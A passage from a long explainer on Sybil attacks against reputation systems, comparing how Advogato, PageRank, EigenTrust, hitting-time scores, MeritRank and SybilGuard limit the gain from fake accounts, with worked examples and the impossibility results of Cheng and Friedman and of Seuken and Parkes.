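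If the account is a bad node, those 288 users are all confused nodes. Even if their capacity averaged only four, the theorem would allow 864 fakes, which is more than the seed could supply. The account's own capacity gives a tighter limit, because any trust from those users had to pass through it to reach other fakes. The account could have brought in up to 199 others if it was two steps from the seed, or 49 if it was three. Ruderman warns that its owner could have done damage by certifying hostile accounts, but reports no case of this.

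According to an unsigned entry on MeatballWiki, a wiki about online communities, spammers got in by guessing or cracking the weak passwords of a few trusted members and using those accounts to certify their own. The theorem covers stolen accounts as well as fooled members, but the limit may still be high. One stolen account three steps from the seed could let in 49 spam accounts.

In a 2009 book chapter, Levien judged that the two trust metrics he had deployed on Advogato achieved their goals, but that good results depended on the real implementation matching the assumptions of the abstract computation. Ruderman had already described several mismatches. Members often certified people based on who they claimed to be, without checking. Certifications were public, which discouraged careless ones but also pressured members to rank their friends as Masters. The site also used certifications in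 a separate metric that chose which diaries to show each reader, so members had a reason to certify entertaining writers who were not especially good or trustworthy developers.

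## How well do PageRank and EigenTrust resist fake identities?

Ruderman recommends PageRank in place of Advogato's metric. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, developed PageRank to rank web pages, and it counts a link from one page to another as an endorsement. EigenTrust applies nearly the same calculation to the members of a file-sharing network. Advogato either accepts or rejects a node, but PageRank and EigenTrust give every node a score, so an attacker's success depends on how much score the fake nodes can collect.

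### A random walk over the endorsements

PageRank is based on a random walk over the forum's trust graph. At each node, the walk stops with probability *p* and otherwise follows one of that node's endorsements at random. A node's PageRank is the probability that the walk ends there. With the usual *p* of 0.15, a walk visits about 6.7 nodes on average (1/0.15). Nodes score well if many others endorse them, especially if those others score well themselves.

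The visitor could also return to the start instead of stopping, and walk forever. A node's score is then the share of time the visitor spends there. Both versions give the same scores, because every visit has the same probability *p* of being the last. A node's score is therefore *p* times the average number of visits it gets per walk.

In the original version of PageRank, each walk starts at a random node. Suppose a forum has 1,000 honest members and Mallory adds 1,000 fakes that endorse only one another. Half of all walks now start among the fakes and never leave, so the fakes hold half the total score, even though no honest member has endorsed any of them. With 9,000 fakes, they would hold 90%. In *Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank*, Farach-Colton, Goldberg and colleagues (2018) prove that every score that doesn't use trusted nodes has this weakness, because an attacker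 who duplicates the whole graph can end up with at least half the total.

Starting every walk at a chosen seed removes this advantage, because a fake that no honest node endorses gets no visits. Ruderman considers using a single web page as the seed, such as the hand-edited directory dmoz.org. He reports that this works surprisingly well but seems unfair to other sites. As a compromise, the walks could start at the main page of a random registered domain. An attacker could still buy starting points, but each would cost about $10.

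### The limit for a good seed

If no walk starts at a bad node, the bad nodes together can hold at most (1/*p* − 1) times the score that the confused nodes held before the attack. Ruderman's proof has one inequality reversed, but the result is correct.

Let *h* be the probability that a walk from the seed ever reaches a confused node, and let *R* be the total score of the confused nodes before the attack. A walk that reaches a confused node stops right there with probability *p*, so *R* is at least *p* × *h*, and *h* is therefore at most *R*/*p*.

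The attack cannot change *h*. Until a walk reaches its first confused node, it follows only the endorsements of good nodes, and Mallory has no control over those. To end at a bad node, a walk has to reach a confused node and then continue, which it does with probability at most 1 − *p*. Therefore:

total score of bad nodes ≤ (1 − *p*) × *h* ≤ (1/*p* − 1) × *R*.

With *p* = 0.15, the factor is 5.67. Suppose D is the only confused node and one walk in five reaches D. At least 15% of those walks stop at D, so D's score before the attack is at least 3%. After the attack, at most 85% of the walks that reach D can go on to Mallory's fakes, so the fakes can hold at most 17% of the total score, however many there are. If the forum admits everyone who scores at least 1%, at most 17 fakes can get in.

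The trick that raised capacities on Advogato doesn't work here. Mallory can still make M1 endorse distant members whom she has fooled, but a walk can use that shortcut only after passing through a confused node, and the proof already assumes that all such walks may end among the fakes.

Farach-Colton and colleagues obtain a similar limit for an attacker who takes over existing nodes. Together, the captured nodes and the attacker's new ones can hold at most about 1/*p* times the captured nodes' original score, or 6.67 times at *p* = 0.15. Unlike Ruderman's factor, this one includes the captured nodes' own score. An attacker can come close to the limit. In a forum of 1,001 members who all endorse one another, each member except the seed has a score of about 0.085%. An attacker who steals one account and makes it endorse only itself raises its score to about 0.56%, which is 6.6 times as much.

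A larger *p* gives stronger protection. The factor in Ruderman's limit is 1 at *p* = 0.5, compared with 19 at *p* = 0.05. But with *p* = 0.5, at most one walk in 16 reaches a fourth step, so the scores mostly measure closeness to the seed.

The seed also gets too high a score. In the forum of 1,001 members, a fair share would be about 0.1%, but the seed gets at least 15% because 15% of walks stop where they started. Farach-Colton and colleagues propose calculating the scores separately from several seeds, keeping each node's lowest score, and rescaling the results to add up to one. A node then scores well only if it scores well from every seed. With *k* seeds, this weakens the protection by a factor of at most roughly 3*k*.

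A theorem shows that the combined scores are accurate if *p* is small enough and a random walk's position quickly stops depending on where it started. However, for a graph of 1,000 nodes, the theorem requires *p* to be below about 1/2,000, even if that dependence disappears after a single step. At that setting, an attacker could multiply the score of a captured node by 2,000 or more. The method may work well at larger values of *p*, since the theorem covers the worst case, but the proofs do not guarantee both accuracy and strong resistance at the same value of *p*.

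Ruderman argues that PageRank also reflects how hard a node is to attack better than Advogato's capacities do. High-ranking websites have many visitors, so they tend to be better protected and charge more for links. This is plausible for websites, but a respected forum member isn't necessarily harder to fool than an obscure one. PageRank is also faster to compute, and it gives two nodes with the same endorsers the same score, whereas Advogato may accept one and reject the other. The only advantage Ruderman sees in Advogato is that it gives a yes-or-no answer, which is convenient for deciding who may post.

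### EigenTrust's version of the walk

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) describes a method for keeping corrupted files off networks whose members, called peers, download directly from one another. After a download, a peer records whether the file was authentic. Peer *i*'s local trust in peer *j*, written *s*ᵢⱼ, is the number of satisfactory downloads *i* has made from *j* minus the number of unsatisfactory ones.

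EigenTrust then converts these values into shares:

*c*ᵢⱼ = max(*s*ᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(*s*ᵢₖ, 0).

Suppose a peer has received nine good files and one bad one from Ann, two good files from Bob, and one good and five bad from Carl. The local trust values are 8, 2 and −4, so Ann gets a share of 0.8, Bob gets 0.2 and Carl gets nothing. The shares always add up to one, so a malicious peer cannot gain influence by reporting enormous values for its friends. But Carl gets the same share as a stranger, and a peer's shares show which peers it prefers without showing whether any of them is good.

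The shares serve as the probabilities for a random walk. EigenTrust starts the walk at a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's designers, and repeatedly updates every peer's global score *t*ᵢ:

new *t*ᵢ = (1 − *p*) × (*c*₁ᵢ*t*₁ + *c*₂ᵢ*t*₂ + … + *c*ₙᵢ*t*ₙ) + *p* × *e*ᵢ.

Here *e*ᵢ is one divided by the number of pre-trusted peers if *i* is one of them, and zero otherwise. Kamvar and colleagues write *a* for the return probability, which corresponds to PageRank's *p*. If a peer trusts nobody, the walk goes from there to a pre-trusted peer. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores settled after fewer than ten updates.

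The network has no central server, so the peers calculate the scores themselves. To stop peers from inventing their own scores, EigenTrust assigns each peer several score managers, which are other peers chosen by a hash function. If the managers report different scores, the majority decides.

### The file-sharing simulations

The main experiments had 63 good peers, three of them pre-trusted, and malicious peers made up between 0% and 70% of the network. The malicious peers connected to the ten best-connected peers and answered a large share of requests. Good peers also supplied a bad file 5% of the time, to represent honest mistakes. When several peers offered a file, the downloader usually chose among them with probability proportional to their scores, but 10% of the time it chose a peer with a score of zero, so that newcomers could earn trust.

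In one experiment, the malicious peers always supplied bad files and endorsed one another in a ring. When they made up 40% of the network, about 87% of downloads were bad without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Kamvar and colleagues attribute most of the remaining bad downloads to mistakes by good peers. Results were almost the same when the malicious peers didn't coordinate.

This is a large improvement, but the ring was easy to defend against because its peers supplied only bad files. Such peers never earn a positive value from a good peer, so no walk from the pre-trusted peers enters the ring. In the terms of Ruderman's proof, the network had no confused nodes. The experiment shows that pre-trusted peers stop a group from gaining trust just by having its members rate each other highly, but it doesn't test what a group can do once good peers trust some of its members.

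Two other experiments did test this. In threat model C, 20 malicious peers in a network with 53 good ones supplied authentic files part of the time as camouflage. They did the most damage when half their files were authentic. At that rate, 28% of all downloads were bad. The camouflage meant more work for the attackers, who in one setting had to supply 1,850 authentic files to get 5,000 bad ones downloaded.

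Threat model D had 63 good peers and 40 malicious peers, who were split into two groups. One group, the spies, supplied only authentic files and used the trust they earned to endorse the other group, which supplied only bad files. With about 500 authentic uploads, the attackers caused around 5,000 bad downloads, twice as many as camouflage caused with the same number of authentic uploads. Kamvar and colleagues expected attackers to prefer this strategy. EigenTrust still did better against it than choosing sources at random.

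The spies exploit EigenTrust's basic assumption that peers who supply good files also give honest ratings. Downloaders have no reason to lower a spy's score, because the spy's own files are always good. EigenTrust rates peers only on the quality of their files and doesn't separately measure how well their recommendations turn out.

The simulations also assumed that the network calculated every score correctly. Kamvar and colleagues warn that a cooperating group of more than 40% of the peers could influence the scores through the managers' majority votes. The simulations of networks with up to 70% malicious peers therefore did not test this attack. If each peer had three randomly chosen managers and 40% of the network were malicious, about 35% of peers would have a malicious majority among their managers.

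Kamvar and colleagues think that a single group is unlikely to exceed 40% unless it uses a Sybil attack. They also describe a simpler use of fakes, which they did not simulate. An attacker registers thousands of identities, supplies one bad file from each, and then abandons that identity. Peers with a score of zero supply 10% of downloads, and the fakes crowd out the honest newcomers among them. Ruderman's limit doesn't help because these fakes never need a positive score. For both problems, Kamvar and colleagues propose requiring some effort to join, such as solving a puzzle that only people can solve.

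### How fakes can more than double a score

*Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* (Traupman, 2007) disputes the claim that EigenTrust withstands collusion. Traupman simulated an online market in which each attacker created up to 50 fake identities and exchanged endorsements with all of them. Even one fake measurably raised the attacker's score, and creating 50 fakes more than doubled it, averaged over 100 attackers.

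The gain comes from repeat visits. Suppose 10% of all walks reach M1. If M1 endorses only honest members and the walks never come back, each of those walks visits M1 once, for a score of 0.15 × 10%, or 1.5%. But if M1 endorses only M2, and M2 endorses only M1, a walk at M1 continues to M2 with probability 0.85 and then returns with probability 0.85. It therefore makes another visit with probability 0.85², or 0.7225. The average number of visits is

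1 + 0.85² + 0.85⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.85²) ≈ 3.6.

M1's score rises from 1.5% to about 5.4%. Hopcroft and Sheldon similarly note in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* (2008) that a web page can often triple or quadruple its PageRank with a single partner.

If M1 also endorses honest members, adding fakes helps because it makes the walk less likely to leave. If M1 gives equal weight to 20 honest members and one fake, the walk rarely goes to the fake and visits M1 only about 1.04 times on average. With 50 fakes, the average is about 2.1. This calculation ignores walks that return through honest members, but it explains why Traupman's attackers kept gaining from additional fakes, though by less each time.

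These scores are still within Ruderman's limit, which applies to the total score of all the bad nodes. When M1 and M2 endorse only each other, M1 has 5.4% and M2 has 4.6%, for a total of 10%, the share of walks that reached M1. The fakes cannot bring in more walks, but they can keep every walk that arrives, and Mallory can direct more than half of the score to one account. If one walk in five reaches D, the limit of 17% still holds.

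Traupman's results differed so much from those of Kamvar's group because the attackers in the two studies started with different amounts of trust. The ring of malicious peers in the EigenTrust experiment had none, so multiplying its trust by 3.6 would still give zero. Traupman's attackers had earned some trust from honest traders and used fake identities to multiply it.

Attackers can also use fakes as disposable accounts. Traupman found that an attacker could endorse a set of fakes, use them to cheat other traders, and discard each one when its reputation fell. This was especially effective for members of the seed, whose fakes scored about nine times as high as other attackers' fakes. Seed members lost only about 5% of their own score by creating them.

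Traupman tried to fix this by comparing each trader's score with the best scores among traders who had received a similar number of ratings. Ratings from fakes increase that number, so they also raise the standard the attacker has to meet. In his simulations, none of the attacks worked for ordinary traders any more, but seed members could still benefit. He acknowledged that he had no proof and that the result might depend on his simulation settings.

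### Counting only the first visit

Hopcroft and Sheldon avoid the problem of repeat visits by scoring a node by the probability that a walk reaches it at least once before stopping. They call this a hitting-time score because it determines the average number of steps an endlessly restarting walk takes to first reach, or hit, the node. If the probability is *r*, that average is (1 − *r*)/(*p* × *r*). For a node that 10% of walks reach, it is 60 steps at *p* = 0.15.

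The relationship between the two scores is simple:

PageRank = *p* × probability of reaching the node × average visits per walk that reaches it.

The node's own endorsements can affect only the last factor. Mallory can raise that factor from 1 to 3.6, but a hitting-time score excludes it. M1's hitting-time score is 10% whether it endorses honest members, M2 or nobody, because the score doesn't depend on what a walk does after first reaching M1.

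M1 can still lower other nodes' scores by withdrawing its endorsements. Hopcroft and Sheldon prove that another node can then lose only the walks that reached it through M1. Since only 10% of walks reach M1, no other node can lose more than 10 percentage points. M1 therefore cannot overtake any node whose score is at least twice its own. A walk that reaches M1 also visits few more nodes before it stops, so at *p* = 0.15, M1 can catch up with at most 13 nodes at once whose scores are at least 50% higher than its own.

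Fakes can still raise M1's score if some walks start at them. Suppose walks start at random nodes and Mallory creates as many fakes as there are honest nodes, each endorsing only M1. Half of all walks now start at a fake, and 85% of those reach M1 at the next step. Of the other half, 10% reach M1, so its score rises from 10% to 47.5%. If a share ρ of walks start at fakes, then by the theorem M1's score can rise from *r* to at most (1 − ρ)*r* + ρ. With a fixed seed that contains no fakes, ρ is zero and M1 gains nothing. Hopcroft and Sheldon aimed to limit the gain because Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman had already proved that a wide class of scores cannot prevent it entirely.

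Liu, Parkes and Seuken (2016), in *Personalized Hitting Time for Informative Trust Mechanisms Despite Sybils*, give each user their own scores by starting the walks at that user. They work out how an attacker could best manipulate each version. In every case, the attacker stops endorsing honest members, and then uses fakes as follows:

| Score | Where walks start | Best use of fakes |
|---|---|---|
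| PageRank | Random nodes | As many as possible, each exchanging endorsements with the attacker |
| PageRank | The user asking | One, exchanging endorsements with the attacker |
| Hitting time | Random nodes | As many as possible, each endorsing the attacker |
| Hitting time | The user asking | None |

In simulations with 500 honest accounts, a single fake moved an attacker up by about 70 places on average under personalised PageRank. Liu and colleagues also tested how well the scores helped honest users find reliable partners. With ten fakes per attacker, personalised hitting time worked best when attackers made up more than 4% of users in networks with few ratings, or more than 10% in networks with many. With very few attackers, other methods did slightly better, including a simple average of all ratings in networks with many ratings.

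With this protection, an exact calculation for every pair of users takes time proportional to the fourth power of the number of users, so Liu and colleagues simulate a large sample of walks instead. They show that this approximation doesn't give attackers any new way to benefit from fake identities.

Traupman had proposed a similar walk that never visits a node twice before returning to the start, which makes exchanging endorsements useless. But his score is a node's share of all visits, so an attacker can still raise it by sending walks to fakes that endorse nobody, which cuts the walks short and reduces visits to everyone else. He proves that the gain is at most a factor of 1/(1 − 0.85³), or about 2.6, and expects it to be much smaller in practice. Shortening walks after they reach M1 doesn't raise its hitting-time score, because that score isn't a share of visits.

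### A chain of fakes

The theorems about hitting time protect against an attacker who wants one account to score well. If Mallory can use several accounts, she can arrange them in a chain, with M1 endorsing only M2, M2 endorsing only M3, and so on. Of the walks that reach each account, 85% continue to the next. If M1 has a score of 10%, the next four have about 8.5%, 7.2%, 6.1% and 5.2%. A market that trusted everyone above 5% would let in M1 and four fakes.

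Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, point out this weakness in systems that pay members in proportion to their scores, where an attacker benefits from the sum of her identities' scores. An endless chain of fakes behind M1 adds at most 0.85 + 0.85² + 0.85³ + …, or about 5.67, times M1's own score, the same factor as in Ruderman's limit for PageRank. With a hitting-time score, Mallory cannot raise M1's own score, but she could still increase her total payment more than sixfold.

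Nasrulin and colleagues tested countermeasures on nearly three years of records from the forum of MakerDAO, a cryptocurrency project. The graph had 2,057 members, and the simulated attackers were among the ten highest-scoring. Raising the stopping probability to 0.4 kept the attackers' gains bounded as they added more fakes. The formula predicts this, since the factor falls from 5.67 to 1.5. But the higher probability also changed the scores of honest members, especially those far from the seed.

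A second countermeasure reduces a member's score if most of the walks that reach them pass through the same intermediate member. This penalises Mallory's chain, where every walk to M2 passes through M1, and in the experiments it distorted the other scores less than a higher stopping probability did. It would also penalise an honest newcomer like D, for whom only B has vouched.

Letting old endorsements lose value over time made the attacks more profitable, because it gave more weight to recent endorsements and the attackers could add new fake identities every week. Nasrulin and colleagues had expected it to help, since an attacker could no longer benefit from an old endorsement indefinitely.

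## Can any reputation score be fully Sybil-proof?

A hitting-time score stops Mallory from using fakes to raise M1's own score, but she can still profit from a chain of fakes behind M1. Whether a score is Sybil-proof therefore depends on what the attacker wants. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) introduced two exact definitions of Sybil-proofness and proved that a large class of scores cannot meet the stricter one.

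Both definitions describe an attacker who splits one node into several. The attacker can divide the endorsements it received from honest members among the new identities, without changing their total, and add any endorsements between those identities. A score is value-Sybil-proof if no such split gives any of the identities a higher score than the attacker had before. It is rank-Sybil-proof if no such split lets any of them match or overtake a member who used to score higher than the attacker.

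Which version matters depends on the use. A website gains from its rank, because the first page of search results brings far more visitors than the second. On an auction site, a seller gains from the score itself. Tang (2008), in *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems*, cites a field experiment in which a seller earned 8.1% more under an established name than under new ones.

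### The mirrored graph

Cheng and Friedman's impossibility theorem applies to symmetric scores. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the graph's shape, so renaming the nodes doesn't change the score at any position. PageRank is symmetric when its walks start at random nodes. A score computed from a chosen seed node is not symmetric, because it depends on which node is the seed.

Suppose a forum has four members: S, A, B and Mallory's account M1. S vouches for A and B, and A vouches for B and M1. B has two endorsements and M1 has one, so assume the score ranks B above M1. Mallory now creates four more accounts, S2, A2, B2 and M2, and gives them the same endorsements among themselves. The graph now has two identical halves, so swapping the names S and S2, A and A2, and so on leaves it unchanged. A symmetric score must therefore give Mallory's account B2 the same value as B.

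The same construction works for any graph in which some member scores higher than the attacker. It resembles Levien and Aiken's copying argument, but Mallory doesn't have to steal a key or fool anyone. If the forum breaks ties at random, she can improve her odds by making more copies. With nine, she owns nine of the ten accounts that share B's score and wins nine times out of ten.

The only fully Sybil-proof symmetric scores are those that never rank anyone above anyone else. Tang mentions the extreme case of a system that gives everybody the same constant score, which nobody can manipulate but which provides no information about anyone.

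The theorem is about rank because a symmetric score can be trivially value-Sybil-proof. If the forum cut everyone's score to a tiny fraction whenever a new account appeared, no attacker could raise a score by adding accounts, but B2 would still tie with B.

Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric score is rank-Sybil-proof even if the attacker can add only one node. To see why, suppose Mallory builds her five accounts in the mirrored graph in four steps. She starts with one account that plays all five roles and splits off one role at a time until the original account has only the role of B2. This account starts below B and finishes level with B, so it must catch up at one of the four steps. If the accounts split off before that step had belonged to other people, the one fake added at that step would have been enough.

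### How a seed breaks the mirror

Now suppose the score uses S as the seed. Swapping S with S2 now changes something, because only S is the seed. No honest member vouches for any of the copies, so a random walk from S never reaches them.

Mallory can connect the copies to the real graph only through M1. With a stopping probability of 0.15, about 61% of walks from S reach B and 18% reach M1. If M1 endorses only B2, at most 85% of the walks that reach M1 continue to B2, so B2 receives at most about 15% of all walks. B2 has the same position in the copy as B has in the original, but only a quarter of B's hitting-time score.

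A seed is necessary for rank-Sybil-proofness but not sufficient. Seeded PageRank isn't symmetric, but M1 can still multiply its score by exchanging endorsements with a fake identity.

Cheng and Friedman also gave conditions under which a score computed from one observer's viewpoint is Sybil-proof. Two familiar rules illustrate these conditions. One scores each member by the maximum flow from the observer to that member, and the other uses only the best single path.

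Maximum flow is value-Sybil-proof. All the trust that reaches any of Mallory's identities must enter through honest members' endorsements of her, and splitting her node doesn't increase the total those endorsements can carry. If two units could reach M1 before the split, at most two can reach any one of her identities afterwards.

Maximum flow isn't rank-Sybil-proof, because Mallory can use a fake account to lower somebody else's score. Suppose the founder's endorsements can carry two units to Mallory's account M1 and one to B, and M1 can pass two units on to B. B scores three and M1 scores two. Mallory then moves M1's endorsement of B to a new account, M2, which nobody endorses. B loses the two units that came through M1 and falls to one, below M1's two. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes maximum flow as rank-Sybil-proof,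 but only on the grounds that no fake can score too highly, which doesn't rule out this attack. Mallory could do the same damage without a fake by withdrawing M1's endorsement of B.

The best-path rule meets both definitions. Suppose each endorsement has a rating between zero and one, and a path's value is the product of its ratings. Any path to a fake must first enter Mallory's part of the graph, and making a path longer never raises its value, so no fake can score higher than M1 did. Mallory also can't lower the score of anyone above her. If B scores higher than M1, B's best path can't go through M1, because that path would be worth at most M1's own score. Loiseau lists a shortest-path rule, PathRank, as both value- and rank-Sybil-proof for this kind of score.

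But the best-path rule has the same weakness as the shortest-path metric that Levien and Aiken analysed, since one fooled member near the observer is enough to give a fake a high score. Neither definition limits how many fakes can score well. If M1 has a maximum flow of two, Mallory can place 2,000 fakes behind M1 and give each a score of two. This satisfies value-Sybil-proofness because no fake's score exceeds M1's original score.

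### When every fake can spend its score

The number of fakes matters when a score entitles its holder to something. *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms* (Seuken and Parkes, 2011) studies file-sharing networks and similar systems, where members do work for one another and nobody can monitor them. Each member's score estimates how much they have contributed minus how much they have consumed, and an uploader uses the scores to decide whom to serve when several people ask for a file. A website owner usually wants one site to rank well, but in these networks every fake with a good score can download files without lowering M1's score. When M2 has used up its score, Mallory can switch to M3.

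Seuken and Parkes proved that such attacks are unavoidable if a scoring rule has four properties:

- Members who have neither given nor received any work don't affect other people's scores.
- Apart from the member who is deciding whom to serve, names make no difference.
- A single favourable report can raise a stranger above the score that unknown members get.
- Nobody can improve their own score, or lower a rival's, by making a false report.

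The condition on names is weaker than Cheng and Friedman's symmetry because it keeps the observer fixed, so the theorem can apply even to a rule that starts from a trusted viewpoint.

Suppose A trusts M1 and knows nothing about C. M1 reports that C has uploaded ten files to M1, and this raises C's score enough for A to serve C. Mallory, who controls M1, could instead create M2 and have M1 report that M2 uploaded the ten files. To A, the two cases differ only in a name, so A must serve M2. A rule that punished M1 for the false report would also punish honest members for true reports, since A cannot tell the two apart.

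Seuken and Parkes call an attack strongly beneficial if the attacker consumes work without doing any, or if repeating the attack makes the ratio of work consumed to work done grow without limit. An attack is weakly beneficial if the attacker does some work and the ratio stays bounded. They classify the attack with M2 as strongly beneficial because creating M2 and reporting on it takes no work.

One proposed remedy gives up the property that one report is enough. It recalculates each score after removing each possible group of up to *K* members in turn, and keeps the lowest result. If an attacker has at most *K* fakes, one of these calculations leaves them all out. Combined with a limit on each member's influence based on the work they have done, this prevents strongly beneficial attacks that use up to *K* fakes. It might be useful where someone can easily get a second internet address but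 not a third. However, for 1,000 members and *K* = 2, a direct implementation needs about 500,000 calculations per score. Newcomers also need more than *K* people to report on them, and when members meet at random, the chance of having *K* reports falls exponentially with *K*.

### How much trust can one member pass on?

Seuken and Parkes (2014), in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*, focused instead on how many strangers a trusted member can recommend. Under what they call strong transitive trust, M1 can do a fixed amount of work for A and then recommend any number of newcomers, each of whom receives at least one unit of work from A. Weak transitive trust only requires that M1 be able to successfully recommend one newcomer.

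With strong transitive trust, the impossibility remains even if we count Mallory's earlier work against what she gains. Suppose M1 does ten units of work for A and then recommends 1,000 fakes. If A does one unit for each fake, Mallory gets 100 units for every unit she contributed. With 10,000 fakes, she gets 1,000 units for every unit she contributed.

Seuken and Parkes's basic rule, Drop-Edge, has this problem. It scores a member by the maximum flow of work from that member to A, minus the maximum flow in the other direction, and ignores reports from anyone currently asking A for work. Ignoring those reports stops people from lying to improve their own chances, but M1 can still recommend fakes without limit.

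One variant gives each recommender a budget. M1's ten units of work earn ten units of trust, and A deducts one whenever M1's recommendation leads A to do a unit of work for somebody else. The fakes can then get up to ten units of work from A. This doesn't lower M1's own score, so Mallory may be able to claim another ten units herself, for a total of about twice what she contributed. A second variant also lowers M1's own score each time. Mallory then gains nothing from the fakes, but honest members lose score when they truthfully recommend someone, so they have a reason not to make recommendations.

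| Rule | Can lying help? | Can members pass on trust? | Can fakes bring a gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop-Edge | No | Yes, to any number of newcomers | Yes, without limit |
| Drop-Edge with a trust budget | No | Yes, within the budget | Yes, but limited |
| Drop-Edge that charges the recommender | Yes | Yes, within the recommender's score | No |
| The same score for everyone | No | No | No |

Seuken and Parkes proved that a rule that ignores inactive members and treats names alike cannot have the best answer in all three columns, even with weak transitive trust. The designer of such a rule has to choose the column in which to accept a worse answer.

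Their model assumes members start as strangers. In a credit network, where people already know one another, a member who vouches for someone agrees to cover that person's debts. If Mallory vouches for M2, she has to pay for whatever M2 consumes, so the fake gains her nothing. Such a network needs people willing to take that risk for each other.

### Does a stricter definition remove the impossibility?

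Stannat and colleagues objected that the 2011 proof treated the attack as requiring no work. M1's recommendation carried weight only because M1 had already worked for A, so that work should be counted. The attack with a single fake identity is then weakly beneficial at best, and the theorem no longer follows from its premises. According to Stannat and colleagues, Seuken and Parkes agreed.

The correction is right, but it doesn't make strongly beneficial attacks impossible. Seuken and Parkes had already counted the initial work in their 2014 paper, and their impossibility result depends on unlimited recommendations. Stannat and colleagues reached a similar result by adding a different premise, parallel-report responsiveness, which requires that the first newcomer's score not fall when M1 recommends a second. Mallory can then have M1 recommend any number of fakes, each scoring at least as high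 as a single fake would have. If that score is enough to receive work, her total gain has no limit, while the work she has to do stays fixed.

They proved a similar theorem for fakes in a chain, without assuming that names make no difference. If each new fake scores at least as much as the one before it, and adding it doesn't lower the earlier scores, the total again grows without limit. Both properties are common in existing systems, including BarterCast, a file-sharing score based on maximum flow.

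Stannat and colleagues therefore give up these two properties. They replace the first with a requirement that fakes side by side behind M1 score no more in total than one fake would, and the second with a requirement that the scores along a chain add up to a finite amount. Many random-walk scores meet both requirements. If 10% of walks reach M1 and M1 endorses 20 fakes equally, the fakes share the 8.5% that a single fake would have received. For a chain, Nasrulin and colleagues' formula limits the total to 5.67 times M1's score at the usual stopping probability.

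Stannat and colleagues prove that no attack is strongly beneficial in terms of scores under a few further conditions, such as that nobody has a positive score unless a chain of real work leads to them. However, some honest newcomers then get a lower score than they deserve. If M1 were an honest member who had received files from 20 honest newcomers, those newcomers would also have to share a score meant for one.

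"Resistant" in this theorem means only that the ratio of an attacker's gain to her contribution is finite. A metric that always let her download 1,000 files for every one she uploaded would still count as resistant. The theorem also measures gains in scores, and Stannat and colleagues need an extra assumption to convert these into gains in work. Personalised PageRank shows that this assumption can fail. Its scores never add up to more than one, but an attacker can exchange very heavy endorsements with a single fake identity and obtain unlimited work. Even a small score may be enough to obtain work. If A always serves whoever has the highest score, a fake with a score of 0.001% will be served before an honest stranger with a score of zero.

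Both groups limit how much trust M1 can pass on. Seuken and Parkes's budget reduces A's trust after each favour, while Stannat and colleagues' conditions divide M1's score among everyone M1 recommends. The older theorem does not hold under the stricter definition, but a member's recommendation still cannot keep its full value for every newcomer if fakes take no money or effort to create.

### The price in accuracy

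A reputation score can resist fake accounts by ignoring most honest people. *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues, 2018) measures this problem with two quantities, spam resistance and distortion.

Spam resistance compares what an attack costs with what it gains. The operator divides its efforts to detect captured accounts among the nodes it doesn't already trust, which determines how expensive each one is to capture. These costs add up to one. The attacker captures some nodes, changes their endorsements, and adds any number of fakes for free. A score has a spam resistance of σ if the operator can set the costs so that, for every attack:

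cost of the captured nodes ÷ the attacker's share of the total score ≥ σ.

PageRank with a trusted seed has a spam resistance of at least *p*, its stopping probability, when the operator makes each node's cost proportional to its score before the attack. This restates the earlier limit of about 1/*p* times the captured nodes' original score in terms of cost.

Distortion measures how far a score is from a reference, which is the share of time that an endless random walk with no restarts would spend at each node. For each node, Farach-Colton and colleagues take the score and the reference value, raise either one to a chosen threshold if it falls below, and divide the larger by the smaller. The threshold keeps large ratios between two negligible values from counting. The distortion of the whole score is the largest of these ratios, so a score that matches the reference has a distortion of one.

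Seeded PageRank overrates the seed. In a forum of 1,000 members who all endorse one another, its distortion is at least 150 with the usual *p* of 0.15. Choosing a more prominent seed can help in other graphs, but with the same *p*, at most 66 nodes in a graph of any size can serve as the seed and keep the distortion to ten or less.

A score that doesn't use trusted nodes has zero spam resistance, by the mirrored-graph argument. A score has unlimited resistance only if it gives every untrusted node a zero, which makes it useless for judging strangers. Farach-Colton and colleagues observed that every well-studied score had low resistance, high distortion or both, but they did not prove that this trade-off applies to all scores.

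Low distortion and high spam resistance are compatible in principle. One version of PageRank computes scores from several trusted seeds and keeps each node's lowest score. Farach-Colton and colleagues, who say Google used this version, proved that it achieves both goals on graphs where a random walk's position soon becomes nearly independent of its starting point. For a forum of 1,000 members, however, the proof requires such a small *p* that the guaranteed resistance is close to zero.

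The guarantee becomes useful on much larger graphs, because the factor by which an attacker can multiply a captured node's score grows far more slowly than the number of nodes. In a graph with a billion web pages and 20 seeds, where a walk's position becomes nearly independent of its start after 30 steps and the distortion is at most two, an attacker who captures one page of average cost can get at most about 1% of the total score, which is still about 11 million times the average page's share.

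## What do SybilGuard and its successors prove?

An attacker can create fake accounts with almost no effort, but connecting them to honest people requires fooling someone or stealing an account. SybilGuard, a scheme from 2006, uses this difference to limit how many fake accounts can get in through each of these connections, called attack edges. Three later schemes, SybilLimit, GateKeeper and SumUp, lower the limit.

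All four use links based on trust between people who know each other. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2008) has each pair of friends share a secret key, which they exchange outside the system, for instance by phone. Mallory therefore can't link M3 to the founder without the founder's consent. She can give all her fakes the key that D shares with M1, but anything they send with it arrives over the same link. If the programmers' forum replaced its endorsements with such links, the one between D and M1 would be the only attack edge, whether Mallory had six fakes or 6,000.

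If Mallory steals an account, all its links to honest members become attack edges, so Yu and colleagues ask members to keep their links below some constant number, such as 30. A network of infected computers helps an attacker only if some of the computers belong to members.

In SybilGuard, each member judges candidates from their own position in the network rather than from a common seed. Two members may therefore reach different verdicts on the same candidate.

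### How fakes slow down a random walk

If Mallory has 6,000 fakes behind one attack edge, cutting that edge separates them all from everyone else. A group of 6,000 real people would normally have many friends outside the group. SybilGuard assumes that no large group of honest users is connected to the rest of the network by so few edges, and that any such group must therefore consist of fakes.

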